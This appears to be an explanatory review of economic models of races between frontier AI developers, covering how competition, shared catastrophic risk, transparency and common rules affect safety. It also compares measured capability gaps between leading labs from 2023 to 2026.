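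The prediction reverses when hostility is strong and the follower is fairly capable. The follower gambles because it has a real chance of winning with technology it doesn't yet understand and regards losing as nearly as bad as a disaster. If it later draws level, it has less need to gamble and the shared risk falls, so an even race can be safer than one in which the follower is slightly behind.

The founding model leaves out this danger because its follower never builds the system, whereas Stafford and colleagues let the follower deploy it. If frontier AI development works as their model describes, a company that is behind might add precautions as it catches up instead of cutting more of them.

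Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer may not reduce the overall risk. They call this risk compensation. If rivals have been avoiding the most dangerous version, a partial fix may persuade them to use it. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so neither of two states deploys it. Research then cuts the chance to 10%, and both decide to deploy. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster has risen from zero to 19%. If the states were already deploying the most dangerous version, a safety improvement does reduce the risk.

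### More companies and the same resources

In the founding model, precautions slow developers down, but there are no budgets. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to be first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a disaster but delays the AGI's arrival.

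If the industry's total resources are fixed, adding firms shifts more of those resources from safety to speed. Suppose two firms with 50 units each spend half on safety, so the winner's system has 25 units of safety work behind it. If five firms have 20 units each and competition leads them to spend only 30% on safety, the winner's system has 6. The numbers are invented, but the model does predict that more firms mean faster development and a greater risk of disaster once one succeeds. The founding model usually predicts more risk too, but for reasons unrelated to budgets.

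The idea of a fixed pool fits advanced chips and experienced researchers better than it fits money. Chips and researchers are scarce, so one company's gain can be another's loss, but a new company can bring in investors who would not have funded the existing ones.

In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm, after allowing for the risk of disaster, only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Suppose there are two firms, a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a disaster is worth −20 to each. If the chance of disaster is 40%, the winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the loser can expect −8 because it faces the same risk without a chance of the prize. Both would prefer that nobody built the system, but each would rather build it than let its rival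 do so. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. In the example, two evenly matched companies each have an expected payoff of −5, the average of the payoffs from winning and losing. If a rule halved the risk of disaster for both without changing their chances of winning, each company's expected payoff would rise to zero. A company that took the same precautions alone might lose the race. A company could therefore sincerely support a binding rule while racing as hard as it can without one. The Harris School of Public Policy quotes Bueno de Mesquita making a similar point about AI leaders who warn of the dangers, call for rules and invest billions. But a company's public support for regulation is only weak evidence that the market has passed the critical number, because the company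 may also want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

Extra resources always speed up development in the model, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of disaster when AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, and raises it if the number is above. A likely reason is that a firm has more to gain from making its own success safe when that success is valuable. Restricting access to computing power could therefore help in a crowded market but do harm in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also think that a cautious public project might help, as might firms that can convincingly commit to going slowly, because rivals would slow down in response.

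*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that each company races harder as more join, if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. It separates two reasons a company goes too fast: it wants to win the prize from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Its main scenario covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to cover this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, with a 4% chance.

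Removing only the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the difference in risk. But the size of the effect depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. All these figures rest on assumed inputs, so they only show how the two incentives could compare.

In the same model, if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. Bostrom, by contrast, expected openness to make races more dangerous by bringing developers closer together. The results differ because complete, immediate sharing removes any lead, while partial sharing leaves a small one to compete for. The paper acknowledges that companies actually publish late and leave things out.

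### When everyone shares the disaster

A natural hope is that a sufficiently terrible risk would make companies stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players can each deploy AGI, and whoever does so first takes the prize, *V*. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

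leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

When the player compares the two, the disaster term cancels out because it is the same in both. Moving first is therefore better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, regardless of the size of *D*.

With the earlier numbers (a prize of 10, a 60% chance of safety, a disaster costing 20 and a deployment cost of 1), the leader can expect −3 and the follower −8. If the disaster cost 200 instead, they could expect −75 and −80, so moving first would still be better by 5.

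A player with no rival would deploy only if its own expected payoff were positive, which requires the prize *V* to be greater than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. In the example, that threshold is 15, while the threshold for moving first is 1.7. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because players deploy there despite expecting to lose by it. A worse disaster widens this region, since doubling the loss from the disaster to 40 raises the upper threshold to about 28 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

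Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In Tan's model, waiting offers no protection because the rival will deploy and expose everyone to the same risk.

The disaster cancels out only if the other player is about to deploy anyway and its system is equally safe. If both could wait while safety research continued, *D* would matter again. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reaches a different result when players can still choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

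The assumption that both developers are equally safe matters just as much. If a follower could get in first only by cutting its own chance of safety from 60% to 50%, moving first would be better by 4 − 0.1*D*, where *D* is the cost of a disaster. It would still gain by rushing at a disaster cost of 20, but above 40 it would do better to let its rival win. The founding model follows the same logic, since a worse disaster lowers enmity and makes teams more careful. Tan considers the opposite case, where a player thinks its own system is the safer one. If it believes it has a 70% chance of safety and its rival has 60%, moving first is better by 6 + 0.1*D*, so greater fear of a disaster makes it hurry more. Fear therefore slows a developer that thinks hurrying would make it more dangerous than its rival, but speeds up one that thinks hurrying would put the safer company in charge.

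Tan therefore predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race on its own. It might convince companies that *D* is larger, but *D* doesn't affect the decision to move first, and companies that trust their own safety work would speed up. A small disaster could also convince them that π is lower, which does affect that decision, but only slightly. In the example, halving π from 60% to 30% raises the threshold for moving first from 1.7 to 3.3, still well below the prize of 10. The AI incidents of 2026 allow a limited test of this prediction.

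Tan thinks a warning shot would help if it led governments to change the payoffs. One option is to make the leader alone liable for an extra loss, which would have to be 2*D*, or 40 in the example, to match the interests of both players. Tan concedes that no company could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so liability is more practical for smaller disasters. The other option is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need about 47% of it to remove the leader's reason to deploy too early.

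Tan argues that monitoring rivals would ease the pressure to rush in an uneven race but could set off a rush in a close one, much as in the founding model. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### Where the models agree and conflict

The table sets out the predictions that separate the models. A dash means that the results described above do not cover the point.

| Model | Who cuts safety | When a rival draws closer | With more competitors | When a disaster would be worse |
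|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Both, the follower more | Less safety | Usually more risk | More safety |
| Han and colleagues | Any company, in a short race with a moderate risk of setbacks | – | More haste | More safety if setbacks are likelier |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Both, if small leads are decisive | Less safety, unless luck matters a lot | – | More safety |
| Stafford and colleagues | A capable, hostile follower | More safety if hostility is strong, less otherwise | – | – |
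| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms | – | More risk | – |
| Tan | Whichever player can deploy first | A rush to deploy | No change | No effect, or more haste if a player thinks itself safer |

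## When can rivals restrain each other without an outside authority?

In most of the models so far, companies choose their precautions once and can't respond when a rival slows down or speeds up, whereas real developers watch each other for years. Researchers disagree about what each developer would do if it expected the others to show restraint, and whether developers could restrain each other without a regulator depends on the answer.

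### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The two-company table is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both were careful than if both rushed. If AI development has this form, a company is better off racing even when it is certain that its rivals will hold back, and rivals can't rely on each other's promises unless someone enforces them.

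Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when this description fits. Their players are countries, but two companies could face the same choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Whoever builds AGI first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*. Players moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*. Acceleration by either player also makes the technology more dangerous, which lowers both players' payoffs by *c*.

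If the rival holds back, accelerating raises a company's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That improvement is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the added danger costs *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger than this, it is a coordination game, in which each company wants to do whatever the other does. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth nothing and *x* is 20%. Accelerating against a restrained rival then gains a company 3. The table gives a company's payoffs for two values of *c*.

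| | Rival holds back, *c* = 2 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 2 | Rival holds back, *c* = 4 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 5 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| **Company accelerates** | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

When *c* is 2, the payoffs are the same as in the two-company table, and accelerating is always better. When *c* is 4, a company that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because its payoff is 5 if it holds back and 4 if it accelerates. It should still accelerate if it expects the rival to accelerate. A company that is unsure should hold back if the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which is 75% here. If *c* were 30, it should hold back at any probability above 10%.

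Despite its title, the RAND report leaves open which game describes the real race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the danger is large enough to make it a coordination game. In the essay's model, neither side gains or loses anything if both hold back. A side that builds superintelligence alone gains *W*, unless it loses control of the system, which has probability *q* and harms everyone by *D*. Building alone is therefore tempting only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% if a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

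The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose. The essay uses this to answer writers who think the fear of losing makes the race inescapable. But that fear still affects how much a company must trust its rival. Take *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and *q* = 20%, which is safely a coordination game. If the harm from losing to a rival is 1, a company should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that the rival will too. If the harm is 10, the figure rises to 81%. A coordination game between bitter rivals could therefore easily end in the same race as a prisoner's dilemma.

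Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a similar conclusion about states, calling the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma". Roussel and colleagues find that the game can change with the capability gap. In their model, a state can pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Evenly matched rivals both race unless they consider a catastrophe very harmful. As the perceived harm rises, the race can become a coordination game, and if the harm is great enough, each side pauses whatever the other does. When one state clearly leads, there is a fourth possibility, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

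Developers' public statements do not show which game they are in. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he replied "I think so" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. Companies in either game could give these answers, because they prefer joint restraint to a joint race in both versions of the table. It would be more revealing to ask whether they would keep to a pause that they could break without punishment.

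Repeated play can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Each player holds back until the other accelerates, then accelerates permanently. This threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if, in the meantime, both players are better off holding back than accelerating together. Restraint would therefore become harder to maintain as companies came to believe that AGI was near.

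### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh study a game in which two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability, *A*, is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for a year gains one unit. Safety, meaning the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, rises at a fixed speed, *g*. Because *g* is less than 1, the capability of a firm that keeps racing eventually exceeds the safety level.

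A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur only when the more capable firm is above the safety level. In the simplest version of the model, the disaster has a constant hazard rate, λ₀. If a pause begins when a system is already above the safety level, the danger continues until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ),

where *A*ⱼ is its rival's capability. Racing alone makes a firm's profit grow at the rate α, and a racing rival reduces that growth by β. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together, at the rate α − β.

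Suppose the two firms are level with each other and with safety. If both pace themselves, moving forever at speed *g*, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they are never in danger. With future profits discounted at a rate *r*, pacing is worth

*P* = 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]

times a firm's current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate:

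*R* = 1/[*r* + λ₀ − (α − β)].

Comparing the two, joint pacing pays at least as well when

λ₀ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. For example, let α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, all per year. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or five years of current profit, and it beats racing once the hazard exceeds 10% a year.

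| Hazard, λ₀ | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 15% a year | 5 | 4 | Either |
| 30% a year | 5 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

The last column depends on two hazard cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety and that neither firm would want to depart from at any point. Racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α, which is 25% in the example. Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 10%. Between 10% and 25%, both are equilibria. If the hazard grows as capability moves further beyond safety, the same cutoffs apply to the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

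The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A leading firm that drops from full speed to *g* while its rival races on gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If the rival slows down too, each firm gets back (1 − *g*)β because it faces a weaker competitor. In the middle region, a firm therefore wants to slow down only if its rival will do the same, as in a coordination game. The loss from slowing down alone can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until a racing rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

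When danger is high enough to rule out perpetual racing, a leader at the safety threshold slows down out of self-interest. Slowing down can keep both firms out of danger for a while, which is worth more to the leader than the lead it loses. A follower cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the more capable firm alone determines the risk.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader either slows down at once or first extends its lead. Once level, the two firms advance together at the speed of safety. A racing follower therefore does not by itself show that restraint has failed, because the theory predicts that the follower will race until it catches up.

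The firms can also start pacing too late. If both are already well beyond the safety level, they must stop advancing and remain in danger until safety catches up. In the example with a hazard of 15%, waiting is worthwhile for up to about a year, which is how long safety takes to catch up with half a year's racing. If the firms are further ahead than that, both do better by continuing to race, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start.

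Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because it raises the safe speed, so firms give up less growth by keeping to it. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 10% to 4% and from 25% to 10%. Greater patience can also help if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to later danger.

### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

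A firm can respond to a rival's speed only if it knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − *g*) units of capability for each year of the lag. The rival can race too once it finds out, but by then the firm already has its lead.

At hazards between the two cutoffs, joint pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the example's numbers and a hazard of 15%, the longest tolerable lag is about 22 months. At 11%, just above the lower cutoff, it is about four months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the lag is. These figures assume that a model becomes dangerous only once its developer deploys it. A company that used powerful models internally could expose both firms to danger earlier.

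The paper suggests that companies could gain by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, report on unreleased models. Each company would then see, before either had deployed anything, that its rival was keeping to the pace.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If rivals learn of stops slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would lose ground and still face the danger its rival created. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that may be irrational and never stop.

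Faster news can backfire in this case. A firm loses less by stopping first, but it also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. One of the paper's examples has a very high hazard, 1 per unit of time, and only about an 8% chance that the rival is rational. If the unit is a year, two rational firms could agree to stop together when news takes slightly longer than 2.3 years to arrive on average. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather wait for confirmation, so both race. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than very little transparency, but only at intermediate levels of trust.

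### Three companies and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In the scenario described earlier, Gan's three companies take 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule. The rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%, or to 4.1% if every company also puts 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%.

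Each company in the model chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Racing companies use 50%, while the common rule allows 0.06%. Companies following the rule still reach the model's endpoint eventually, because computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 2,900-fold in 69 months. The delay gives safety knowledge time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

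A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard, summed over the whole period, by enough to make up for what the company loses by waiting. The table shows the required reduction, where 1% means a fall of 0.01 in that total.

| Reason to avoid delay | Racing company | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Rivals bear part of the harm | 0.50% | 0 |
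| A rival may win the prize | 7.5% | 0 |
| **Total** | **8.3%** | **0.25%** |

A disaster at any of the companies would destroy all three businesses, but each company counts only its own loss, a third of the harm. It will therefore wait only if waiting reduces the hazard by three times as much as it would require if it counted all the harm. The contest also discourages waiting, because each month of head start improves a company's odds against each rival by about 8%. If companies counted all the harm, the contest would add only 2.5% to the required reduction. Ignoring two-thirds of the harm triples that to 7.5%, so the two incentives reinforce each other. A common rule removes both because the companies all arrive together and decide as a group.

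One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of a common rule's reduction, because the rivals still want the prize and each of their systems can cause a disaster. A smaller cut might even lead rivals to speed up. With three companies, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each would keep anyway, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times as much.

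Gan's results differ from Fudenberg and Koh's partly because of two assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms adjust as they go, so one can hold back expecting the other to respond, whereas Gan's companies each choose a single research share for the whole period, which rules out conditional restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger also comes only from the most capable system, so a leader can remove it temporarily by slowing down, but in Gan's model every company adds to the danger and can remove only its own part. Gan's results are therefore a poor guide to what companies could achieve by watching and responding to one another, but they show why a pledge might fail if companies have no way to respond to each other.

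Audits that make companies devote more computing power to safety reduce the risk but don't slow the race. If all three companies raise safety's share of their computing power to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, slightly lower than if one company almost stopped its capability research. But the racing companies also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less computing power for customers. Better safety methods also reduce the risk but speed up the race. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 66%, rather than 63%, because companies would race faster. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow developers down.

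All these inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to spend that much. The model can show how much different rules would change the outcome if the scenario were correct, but it cannot show that competition would make development take 18 months, because that figure is an input.

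The calibration fails for some plausible inputs. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes a 50% research share the companies' best choice. A shorter race concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so speeding up avoids more exposure and slowing down becomes less valuable. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, companies race at the maximum speed in the 9- and 12-month cases. The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because discounting and the harm that companies ignore are then enough to make them go faster than the calibration assumes. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10%, although the questions were not specifically about a full-speed race.

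A common rule also has much less effect if it can delay the companies by no more than 12 months. They then take 30 months, and the risk is still 47%. The effect is smaller too if the full-speed risk is 25%. A rule without the 12-month limit then reduces the risk to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

### What would a public call for a slowdown do?

In September 2026, the heads of several American developers publicly supported slowing development. In a prisoner's dilemma, such statements don't change what any company does. Each company wants its rivals to slow down, so it has reason to call for a slowdown even if it intends to keep racing.

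In a coordination game, a call for restraint works if it makes each company confident enough that the others will hold back. Words alone may not do this, because a company that plans to accelerate also gains from persuading its rival to slow down. In the earlier table with *c* = 4, that company earns 4 if its rival holds back and 1 if it doesn't. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways of checking what each side is doing.

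Fudenberg and Koh's prediction depends on the level of hazard. If the hazard is low, companies keep racing whatever their leaders say. If it is intermediate, a call to slow down could move them from racing to pacing by changing what each expects of the other, provided they can see each other's progress soon enough and have not gone too far beyond safety. If it is high, they would have reason to slow down even without a call. *Racing to Ruin* adds the possibility that everyone supports stopping but waits for someone else to go first.

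Gan's model implies that developers' calls to slow down fail unless they lead to a rule that binds every company. If one developer slowed down without such a rule, its rivals would slow down somewhat, but most of the risk would remain.

If nobody slowed down after a call to do so, that would fit a prisoner's dilemma, a low hazard, a lack of trust or Gan's contest for the prize. It would be more informative if the leader slowed down while its followers kept racing. Fudenberg and Koh expect this when pacing succeeds, while Roussel and colleagues expect it when a follower takes advantage of a cautious leader. Once the follower catches up, it slows down too in Fudenberg and Koh's account, but tries to get ahead in Roussel and colleagues' account.

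## Did the gap between developers close, and did rivals know it?

Testing the founding model requires a measure of the capability gap, Δ. The most consistent one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research group, calculates it by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year. A gap in points can be converted into months of progress using these rates.

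### The lead on public tests

The table ranks developers by the best model each had released by the date shown, using the scores Epoch published in September 2026. It leaves out companies that had only adapted another developer's model. The last column counts the rivals within six months of the leader, meaning within 3 points at the earlier rate and 7 at the later one.

| Date | First | Second | Third | Lead over second | Lead over third | Rivals within six months |
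|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2023 | OpenAI, 126.2 | Anthropic, 121.1 | Google, 114.7 | 10 months | 23 months | 0 |
| End of June 2024 | Anthropic, 130.0 | OpenAI, 128.8 | Google, 127.2 | 2.4 months | 5.7 months | 2 |
| End of January 2025 | OpenAI, 142.7 | DeepSeek, 139.7 | Google, 136.2 | 2.5 months | 5.6 months | 2 |
| End of February 2026 | OpenAI, 156.2 | Anthropic, 155.0 | Google, 154.6 | 1.1 months | 1.4 months | 3 |
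| Mid-August 2026 | Anthropic, 162.5 | OpenAI, 161.7 | Moonshot, 157.3 | 0.7 months | 4.4 months | 5 |

Between August 2023 and June 2024, the lead over second place shrank from ten months to about two, and it was also narrow on each of the later dates. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year. OpenAI's o1 stayed there the next longest, a little over three months by Epoch's count.

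Comparing five dates misses leads that opened and closed between them. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it took a lead of 7.5 points over Google, equal to more than six months. Five weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and cut the lead to 3 points. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro opened a lead of 5.8 points, about five months, and Anthropic took almost seven weeks to close it. Large leads still occurred after 2023, but they no longer lasted. This makes the founding model harder to test, because a developer can't hire a safety team or rewrite its policies in the few weeks that a lead lasts. It could change how long it tests a model before release that quickly.

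The ranking at the top is also uncertain, so a lead of less than a month is best read as a tie. For February 2026, Epoch's 90% intervals run from 153.7 to 159.7 for OpenAI's best model and from 153.3 to 156.6 for Anthropic's, so either could have been ahead. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. In its September data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but in an earlier set of scores GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3.

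By November 2026 the record score was 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top. These scores come from a later recalculation, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

Artificial Analysis, a testing firm with its own index, also put Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65 (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). But the gaps were small enough that the leader depended on the task. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks but judged it weak at software engineering. Lee had found a similar split in the previous generation, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,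 but not on software engineering*: GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by 2 points and set a record in mathematics, but was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

How much these gaps should matter in the founding model depends on how long full precautions would delay a release, which nobody knows. If the delay is six months, the ten-month lead of August 2023 gives a Δ of 1.7, enough for the leader to take every precaution at any level of enmity. The one-month lead of February 2026 gives a Δ of 0.18. The leader's safety level equals Δ/*e*, so an enmity of 0.5 would limit it to about 0.35. If full precautions took only two weeks, the model would predict no cut in safety at either date.

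### How many rivals were close

No developer was within six months of OpenAI in August 2023. Three years later, five were within six months of Anthropic: OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI. DeepSeek and Meta, 7.3 points behind, were just outside that limit.

The number of rivals within three months of the leader hardly changed. It was zero in August 2023, one in June 2024 and January 2025, two in February 2026 and one in August 2026. The number within six months grew, but whether that matters depends on the model. In the founding model with public information, the leader responds only to its nearest follower, so the race would have become more dangerous between mid-2024 and August 2026 only because the lead over second place shrank from 2.4 months to 0.7. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, every firm in the race adds to the risk, so the growing group a few months behind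 would have increased the danger.

Chinese developers contributed much of that growth, but American companies have made every model at the frontier since 2023. Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Models with openly published weights have been closer to the frontier, but they were not catching up. Epoch put them three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models in a 2025 analysis, and four months, or 8 points, behind in the first months of 2026.

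These lags are imprecise. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains why the methods disagree. Frontier scores jump with new releases, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier frontier models. Measuring from the release of the better model understates the lag, and measuring from the release of the worse one overstates it. DeepSeek's R1 came out five weeks after o1, which scored higher, and just over four months after o1-mini, which scored lower. Epoch's trend line, the kind of measure scaling01 prefers, had reached R1's score a little over two months before R1's release.

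### What rivals could not see

Everything so far concerns released models. Rivals could usually try these and read their benchmark results within days. Unreleased models are harder to judge, and two cases show how far the public ranking can be from the real one.

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, so DeepSeek at least knew that it existed. OpenAI did not release o3 until April. Epoch later scored it 7.3 points above R1, a gap equal to about six months of progress, while 3 points separated R1 from the best model OpenAI had released by January. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, so the true gap in January was probably between 3 and 7.3 points.

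Claude Mythos Preview is a more striking case. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partner organisations had already been using it to fix bugs, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but it was not publicly available. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the jump at more than eight months of progress in two months. At Epoch's average rate, eight months is about 9 points. If the jump started from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model in February, Mythos Preview would have scored about 164. This rough calculation would put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the same weeks that the public scores showed OpenAI five months in front.

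Anthropic attributed the jump to its human researchers, not to help from AI, but kept the details secret because the research was sensitive. Rivals therefore learned that a large advance was possible, but not how to make it.

### How fast was Anthropic improving?

The most detailed outside look at a developer's hidden progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

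METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

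Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its progress appear to have sped up more than it did, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. If that is right, a leading developer could use its AI to extend its lead. Suppose two developers start level, and one improves by 28 points a year and the other by 14. After three months they are 3.5 points apart, but public scores still show a tie if the faster one hasn't released anything in that time.

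Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that it had left things out and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic's stated reason is direct evidence that competition affects what a developer lets outsiders see. It does not show that competition made Anthropic less careful, since a company worried about a dangerous race might also keep its methods from rivals.

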